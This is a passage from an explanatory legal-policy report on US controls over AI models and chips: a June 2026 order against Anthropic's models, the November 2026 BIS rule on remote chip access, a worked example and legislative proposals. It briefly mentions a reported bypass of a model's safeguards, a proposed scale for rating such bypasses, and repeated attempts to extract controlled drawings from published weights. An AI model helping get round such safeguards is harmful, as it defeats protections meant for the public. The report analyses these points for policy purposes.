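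The secrecy also made it hard to rule out a grudge against Anthropic as the motive. The company was fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. Its request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests a wider concern about cyberattacks, but only Anthropic received a legal order. Published criteria would have let outsiders judge whether the difference in treatment was justified.

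### After the withdrawal

Commerce has not turned the letter into a general rule on models, although Mayer Brown had suggested using the temporary 0Y521 series for one. The rule BIS published in November concerns chips and remote use of their computing power. Developers still have no published test for which models would prompt a letter like the 12 June one.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the bypass in the Amazon report would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same work. With such a scale, officials might still have disagreed, but they and the company would at least have been arguing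 about the same question.

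## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that treated online use of Anthropic's models as an export, then withdrew it before any court could rule on it. In November it published a regulation on online access to chips. Companies headquartered in China need a licence to obtain the most advanced American AI chips, even for delivery outside China, but they could rent time on the same chips in someone else's data centre, for example in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted such rentals in an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment on it.

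### Renting chips instead of buying them

As BIS tightened limits on sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably sent some of those chips on to China. But a data centre could also keep its chips and sell their computing power to Chinese customers over the internet, which seemed to be legal.

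Companies had good reason to think that supplying computing power was not subject to the EAR, because BIS itself had advised that it was not. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would enforce licence requirements for chips going to Chinese companies' operations abroad. But according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the department did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

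The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), saying it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales. The announcement also described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. The term "Super Intelligence" comes from an executive order that substituted it for "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents.

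### What section 744.24 requires

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to some foreign data centres. The requirement applies if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of the 22 countries in Country Group D:5. In practice, these are mostly Chinese companies. The requirement also covers later sales between foreign companies. No licence exceptions are available, but BIS will review applications case by case, without presuming that it should refuse them.

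The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined total processing performance of all the chips. TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An Nvidia H100 can do about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832 when calculated from the unrounded figure. The 758th H100 therefore takes a data centre over the threshold. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it, according to National Law Review's calculations.

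| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence. Running constantly at peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to complete the 10^26 operations at which the 2025 control on weights began. They would need about ten months for 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the most that any released Chinese model had used in training by October, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Real training runs are much less efficient, so a company that stayed below the threshold could not train a leading general model in a reasonable time. It could still run a large model for many users or train smaller ones.

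BIS adds up the computing power that all restricted companies receive at a data centre, so ten Chinese companies renting 80 H100s each would apparently exceed the threshold together. It also combines "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system, even if they are connected only digitally. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting one large training run between two cities. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, but that would be more useful for running models or small experiments than for one large training run, which needs the chips to work together.

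The rule exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system may only rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Norway to decide which shoes to show its customers. The exemption would not apply if the system also wrote the shoe descriptions, because systems that generate new content are excluded.

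To curb smuggling, BIS also required a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent do not need this licence if their suppliers file monthly reports. American data centre companies can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia more easily than local ones, but they must still comply with section 744.24.

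### Checking the customer's customers

A seller needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, but under the EAR this includes being aware that the use is highly probable. BIS also expects the seller to check for such use. For example, an American server maker that sells to a data centre in Norway must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and be able to show it to BIS.

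If the Norwegian company can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. This puts pressure even on data centres with no restricted customers, because a company that promises its customers confidentiality may have to choose between that promise and its supply of chips.

The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule by creating a spin-off abroad. But the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS is reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. A Singaporean start-up with a Chinese investor who has a 10% stake would show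 up in the checks, although it probably would not count as a Chinese company.

A seller that ships chips without a licence must also warn the buyer that using them later for a restricted purpose will require one. The warning matters because the rule applies to the buyer too.

### When the use changes but the chip does not move

The EAR control transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, and a change in how someone uses an item can count as a transfer. Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*, about an earlier scheme for approving data centres, already described transfers to new end uses or end users inside one country. In the November 2026 rule, BIS applies the same idea to computing power by treating a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer that needs authorisation.

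Suppose the Norwegian data centre lawfully buys 2,000 H100s to serve European hospitals, and two years later leases 800 of them to a company in Shanghai. The chips stay in the same racks, and the Shanghai company receives only the results of its calculations. Under section 744.24, the data centre has still made a transfer, and it needed a licence from BIS before doing so. It would have needed one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American company.

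This goes further than requiring a British firm to get permission before it passes an American drone drawing to a German subcontractor, because the Shanghai company never receives a chip. Chips also remain under American control however many times they change hands. Robson (2025), in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, had already warned operators that the controls follow the hardware "in perpetuity". Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not let an operator use the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

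Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. This is a gap because it is hard to see what new transfer a data centre makes by continuing to use its chips as before. In practice, BIS may not need a new transfer, because it can refuse a data centre its next generation of chips, which is a serious threat.

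BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were illegal all along. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now reads this as covering chips for a data centre in which a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. The older rule has no minimum amount of computing, so the two rules can catch different data centres:

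| Data centre in Norway | Leased to one Chinese company | Older rule, as BIS reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 | Licence needed, because the share is 60 per cent | No licence needed, because the total is 9.5 million TPP |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | No licence needed, because the share is 10 per cent | Licence needed, because the total is 15.8 million TPP |

BIS advises companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and National Law Review describes them as a retroactive ban. BIS can answer that the 2023 rule concerned shipments of chips, while its earlier advice concerned the service of supplying computing power, and that the phrase "for an entity" is broad. That answer is convincing if a Chinese company secretly paid for the chips, but much less so if an operator bought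 its own chips and later found that one Chinese customer was using most of them, since BIS had told cloud companies that the service was not its concern.

### The bill that Congress has not passed

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department restrict foreign adversaries' remote access through cloud services to American technology, including AI chips. The bill had passed the House but had not become law when BIS issued its rule. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

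The case against BIS is that ECRA gives it power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and someone who rents computing power receives no item. If existing law already covered renting, BIS would have had little reason to ask for the bill. BIS responds that the rule is a "logical extension of existing controls". The agency already required a licence to send these chips to Chinese companies, and it now also asks what a data centre will do with them.

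BIS's answer is strong when the data centre has not yet received the chips. Shipping a chip to Norway is plainly an export, and BIS has long restricted exports based on how the recipient will use them, as with missile and nuclear work. The answer is weaker when a foreign operator changes how it uses chips it already owns, because BIS is then regulating a foreign company's services by calling them a transfer, and it is weakest when the operator has changed nothing.

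The rule's main gap is that, as National Law Review notes, it does not restrict a Chinese company from renting computing power inside the United States. A transfer in this sense can only happen within a foreign country, and chips in a Texas data centre have never left the United States. The bill's language about remote access is broad enough to cover such rentals.

By early December, no lawsuit against the rule was publicly known. Companies can file comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing data centres. Morrison Foerster suggested that they object to the threshold and to how BIS adds up linked sites. ECRA's limits on judicial review would make a lawsuit difficult, as they would have for Anthropic's customer Legion. An operator that BIS penalised for continuing an old service would probably have the best case.

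### The same reasoning applied to hosted models

The rule regulates chips, but it already affects some models that companies offer online. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's explanation of the rule extends the licence requirement to data centres whose non-Chinese customers are training models for a Chinese company or "providing SI models to a D:5 company". If a French company runs its model in the Norwegian data centre and sells access to a bank in Shanghai, the data centre may be supplying computing power "for" the bank.

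BIS's wording does not settle whether "providing" a model requires handing over its weights or only answering questions with it, or whether to count all the French company's chips or only those that serve Chinese customers. One bank's questions would rarely keep 758 H100s busy, but questions from all the Chinese customers of a popular model might, if BIS adds them together.

The model's origin makes no difference. The same question would arise if the Shanghai bank used a Chinese open-weight model on the same chips, even though BIS has no control over that model's published weights. BIS can therefore use its control over the chips to restrict the use of models that it could never have kept from spreading. But this works only while the most useful chips are subject to American law.

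BIS could also apply the change-of-use idea to model weights. Suppose an American developer exports its private weights to the Norwegian company's servers to serve European hospitals. If the Norwegian company later opened the model to a Chinese military laboratory, BIS could call that a new use of an exported item and require a licence, without having to argue that each of the model's answers was an export. Although the November rule removed ECCN 4E091, BIS could still write an end-use control for weights or impose one on the Norwegian company by letter.

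This reasoning would not cover the most common arrangement, in which an American developer keeps its weights on servers in Virginia and a customer in Beijing uses the model through a website. The weights and chips stay in the United States, so nobody abroad has an exported item to put to a new use. To restrict that customer, BIS would have to argue, as it did in June, that access to the model is an export, or wait for Congress to pass a law like the Remote Access Security Act.

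The November rule also differs from the June order in whom it restricts. It applies based on where a customer company has its headquarters, so it does not restrict a Canadian user or a French engineer at an American laboratory. A model service that copied this approach would need to check business customers and their owners, which is difficult but possible, instead of asking millions of people for their nationality. The approach would miss a Chinese intelligence officer who opened a personal account under a false name, one of the risks the June order arguably addressed.

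## The cases compared, with one AI model taken through each rule

Since 1946 the United States has controlled drawings, ideas, computer code, satellites, model weights and, most recently, online access to models and chips. The nine cases differ in what triggered the control, who decided and whether a court had a role.

| Case | What was controlled | What triggered control | Who decided | What was exempt | Court review | What happened |
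|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth's drone research | Technical data on plasma actuators | Giving foreign students access and taking files to China | State Department, then a jury | Public information and unrestricted university research | Yes, conviction upheld | Four-year prison sentence |
| Nuclear weapons information | Weapon design data, whoever produced them | Creating the data | Congress | Only what the government releases | One trial judge | The secret came out and the government dropped the case |
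| Encryption and gun files | Software and printable files | Sending abroad or posting online | State, later Commerce | Printed books, later most published code | Several rulings, none binding against an export control | Encryption mostly freed, ready-to-print gun files still controlled |
| Satellites and AUKUS | Satellites, parts and know-how | Exports and technical help | Congress, State and Commerce | Since 2024, vetted British and Australian users | No, companies settled | Most commercial satellites left the Munitions List |
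| Pentagon contracts | Use of delivered data, and Anthropic as a supplier | Signing a contract, or refusing a term | The contract, or the Defense Secretary | Work outside the affected contracts | Two courts, opposite results | One ban blocked, one in force |
| ECCN 4E091 | Unpublished weights of very large models | Sending weights abroad or to a foreign person | Commerce | Published weights, online access, regular staff | No | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 |
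| Training data and outputs | Technical data in a data set, model or answer | Letting a foreign person obtain them | Mostly the developer | Public information | No | Little official guidance |
| June 2026 order | Two Anthropic models | Any access by a foreign person | Commerce Secretary, by letter | At first nothing, then listed partners and staff | Lawsuit withdrawn | Lifted after 18 days |
| November 2026 rule | AI chips in foreign data centres | Supplying enough computing power to Chinese and other restricted companies | Commerce, directed by the Treasury and National Security Council | Recommender systems | No known lawsuit by early December | In force |

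### The differences that matter most

Publishing a file ends some of these controls and violates others. The Commerce Department generally loses its power over technology once anyone can download it, although ready-to-print gun files are an exception. Under the ITAR, posting technical data without approval is usually a violation, and only the government can release nuclear weapons data. An AI company that wants to publish its weights therefore first has to know which department controls them.

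The rules also restrict different people. The ITAR and the June order depend on a person's nationality, while ECCN 4E091 and the November rule depend mainly on where a company has its headquarters. Nuclear secrecy rules apply to Americans as much as to foreigners. A nationality test first affects a laboratory's own engineers, whereas a headquarters test mostly doesn't affect them but requires sellers to find out who owns their customers.

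In most of the cases, someone received something like a weekly report, a diskette or an explanation of a failed rocket launch. Under the June order and parts of the November rule, the user might receive only answers or the results of calculations. Lawyers have questioned the Commerce Department's authority for both.

Finally, companies could predict controls based on computing use or chip counts, because a developer knows roughly how many operations it will use to train a model and a data centre can count its chips. Anthropic, however, learned of its licence requirement from a letter that arrived on a Friday evening, and nobody had published the criteria. Judges have clarified the rules less than one might expect from the number of lawsuits, because the government dropped its case against The Progressive, relaxed the encryption rules before Bernstein's rehearing and lifted the June order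 a week after a customer sued.

### One model under five sets of rules

In this example, an American company trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Some of the training data come from an Air Force contract and include unclassified drawings of a drone's flight controls. A Canadian engineer works on the weights in the company's California laboratory. A British hospital uses the model through a website that runs on servers in Virginia. A firm headquartered in Shanghai also uses the model, but the company serves it from the company's own data centre in Singapore. The company keeps a copy of the weights there and has set aside 400 Nvidia B200 chips for the firm.

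| Rule | Canadian engineer | British hospital | Shanghai firm, served from Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITAR, if the model can repeat the drawings | Licence needed | Licence needed if the hospital can obtain the drawings | Approval needed to send the weights to Singapore, and again to serve the firm |
| Ordinary EAR | No licence | No licence | No licence, unless the firm or its purpose is restricted |
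| ECCN 4E091 as it stood | No licence for a permanent employee | No licence | No licence for online access, but security conditions for the weights in Singapore |
| Letter like that of June 2026 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| November 2026 rule | No licence | No licence | Licence needed, because 400 B200s exceed the threshold |

**ITAR.** If the model can repeat the drawings, the company should treat the weights as technical data, and letting the engineer work with them is a deemed export to Canada. The ITAR exemption for Canada was written for trade with that country and probably does not cover an employee in California. If she once held Chinese citizenship, the State Department would also treat her access as an export to China, and its policy is to refuse licences for China.

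The hospital's questions about patients are harmless, but the company has a problem if the hospital's staff could get the drawings by asking. The AUKUS exemption would not help unless the hospital had become an Authorized User, which a hospital has little reason to do. In Singapore, the exclusion for encrypted storage would not cover running the model. The company would do best to retrain the model without the drawings. It would then need approval only for foreign staff who open the drawings.

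The EAR does not cover items that the State Department controls exclusively. To apply the Commerce Department's rules on weights and models, we therefore assume from here on that the State Department has ruled that these weights are not technical data.

**Ordinary EAR.** No ECCN now covers the weights of a general model, so the engineer can work on them and the company can copy them to Singapore without a licence. Under the Commerce Department's published advice on cloud software, neither customer receives an export merely by using the model. If the Shanghai firm works for a Chinese military-intelligence agency, the company's American staff could need a licence to support it. Some of the model's answers could also need a licence, such as one that explains a controlled manufacturing process.

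**ECCN 4E091.** The company's model was trained with three times the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the exemption for closed models weaker than the best published one probably would not have covered it.

Even so, the company would not have needed a licence for any of the three if its Singapore site met the security conditions, because a licence exception let American companies store their weights there. If a Singaporean company had received the weights and run the site, BIS would have presumptively denied a licence, because Singapore was not among the favoured places. BIS would thus have controlled who kept the weights in Singapore without stopping the Shanghai firm from using the model.

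**A letter like that of June 2026.** Every use by a foreign person would need a licence as soon as the letter arrived, including the engineer's work in California. If the Commerce Department later relaxed the requirement on the terms it gave Anthropic on 26 June, the engineer could return to work, but the hospital would still need a licence because the list named only American institutions. The company could argue that the hospital receives no technology. To test that argument in court, it would have to either disobey and risk penalties, or obey and lose customers while it sued.

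**The November 2026 rule.** The 400 B200s have a combined performance of 14.4 million TPP, above the 12 million threshold. With 300 chips the total would be 10.8 million, and the company would need no licence unless other restricted companies used chips at the same site or a linked one. The exemption for recommender systems would not apply.

Renting the chips from a Singaporean operator would not help, because the rule also covers parties behind the operator's direct customer, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

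The count would be less clear if the same 400 chips also answered questions from shops in Jakarta, and the Shanghai firm accounted for a quarter of the work. The relevant total could then be 3.6 million, for the Shanghai firm's share, or 14.4 million, for all the work. A company below the threshold may still need a licence, because BIS can tell it that specified items pose an unacceptable risk of restricted use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

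The simplest way around the November rule would be to serve the Shanghai firm from Virginia, using chips that have never been exported. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored the House-passed Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that existing "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access. The company could cite his statement if the Commerce Department claimed that they do.

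### The same model with published weights

If the company posted the weights on an open website, most of the Commerce Department's controls on the model would no longer apply. The weights would no longer be subject to the ordinary EAR, and 4E091 would not have covered them. The engineer, the hospital and the Shanghai firm could all download them without a licence.

A letter like the one in June would have little effect after publication, because the provision on military intelligence covers only items subject to the EAR. To stop the company beforehand, Commerce would have to argue that posting the weights is an export that needs a licence, even though its own regulations treat posting technology as publishing it. The company could also raise a First Amendment claim, which would be stronger for published weights than for paid online access.

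Publishing the weights makes matters worse under the ITAR, because if they can reproduce the flight control drawings, the company has released technical data to everyone, including people in China. The developer of a closed model can block a suspicious question or remove the model, but anyone who has the weights can keep trying to extract the drawings for years without the developer's filters. The company therefore needs much stronger evidence that the drawings cannot be recovered, or a version trained without them. Its Air Force contract may also forbid publication.

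The November rule would still apply to the chips, so the company would need a licence to keep serving the Shanghai firm from 400 B200s in Singapore, even though the firm could download the model and run it on chips in China.

### Proposals for a standing regime

None of these rules would let officials block a dangerous model for everyone under criteria they had published in advance. Several proposals would do part of this.

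#### A temporary listing with published criteria

Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, suggests using the EAR's temporary 0Y521 series to control AI models under published criteria. In January 2020 BIS used the series to control software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, and required a licence for exports to every country except Canada.

On those terms, the Canadian engineer could keep working on the company's model, while a French colleague would need a licence. The company could test its model against the criteria before release.

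The main objection is that a listing controls an item, which the British hospital never receives. BIS would still have to establish that online access is an export, the question the June order left open. If it could not, the listing would work much like 4E091, though it would use a better measure of danger than the number of training operations. The company could also avoid the control by publishing the weights, unless BIS changed its definition of published information.

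#### A legal process for blocking unsafe models

Two efforts in Congress would let officials block a model because it is dangerous, whoever uses it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would require audits that depend on a developer's revenue and resources, and create an under secretary of commerce for AI security who could license independent organisations to carry out assessments. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

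Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Like export controls, the FRONTIER Act gives authority to the Commerce Department and threatens penalties. Its independent assessors resemble the outside inspectors that 4E091 required for foreign data centres. But it drops the nationality test. If officials suspended the example model, the company would have to withdraw it from American users as well as from the hospital. That makes more sense than restricting access by nationality if the danger is a flaw in the model's safeguards.

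Proof is the main difficulty. In June the government and Anthropic could not agree whether the reported bypass was serious, and "imminent catastrophic risk" is a higher standard than the Commerce Department had to meet then. Officials may act too late if they wait for proof, or shut down a safe model if they act on a rumour. A short deadline and a prompt court hearing would limit the harm from a mistake and help the law survive a free-speech challenge. Trump raised a broader objection in September, writing that the regulation AI executives were asking for would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly implemented.

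#### Access for vetted users

A developer could give its most capable models only to organisations that it or the government has checked. Lutnick's letter of 26 June took this approach to Mythos 5. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners the same day and said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Like the AUKUS exemption, this approach uses a list of users instead of a separate licence for each transfer.

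The British hospital would need a way onto the list, which British institutions did not get in June. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without leading developers negotiate guarantees of access in advance. A guarantee would let the hospital plan, but the British government would have to trust Washington to honour it during a security scare.

Reddie sees a problem in deciding who should check users. Developers know more about their models than officials do, but they earn money from every customer they approve. If the law made them monitor users and judge their intentions, private companies would decide who may use a strategically important technology. Government vetting would avoid that conflict of interest, but it would be slower and could favour institutions that officials already know.

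#### Emergency shutdowns and bans

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend them or cut off users. In certain emergencies the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would give the government explicit power to do what the June order did in practice through export law.

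The bill suits a closed model that runs on the company's own servers. If the company published the model's weights, it could turn off its website but not the copies on other people's machines. Congress would have to either exempt open weights, which are the hardest to recall, or in effect ban developers from publishing advanced models.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September that they would introduce a bill to permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligence. Their plan is closer to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty than to any export rule, because it would stop Americans from building superintelligence at all. A summary of the bill defines superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". That is much broader than the institute's definition, and officials would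 need to decide which humans and tasks to use for the comparison. Without a published test, the example company could not tell whether its next model was illegal until after training.

#### Congress and the chips

Some bills would affect models only through the hardware. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). This resembles Congress's review of large arms sales. Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution, but the President could veto it. Since his own administration would have chosen to grant the licence, opponents would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto.

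Chip restrictions may become law before rules on AI models. As of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, but the House version had no comparable provision. Bills on models will probably wait for the new Congress in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for safety requirements on the most advanced models, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain while Trump remains President.

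According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), states may act sooner. Whether their laws would last depends on which federal approach Congress adopts. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, while the outline of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan published on 19 November would generally let states enforce any law at least as protective as the federal one.
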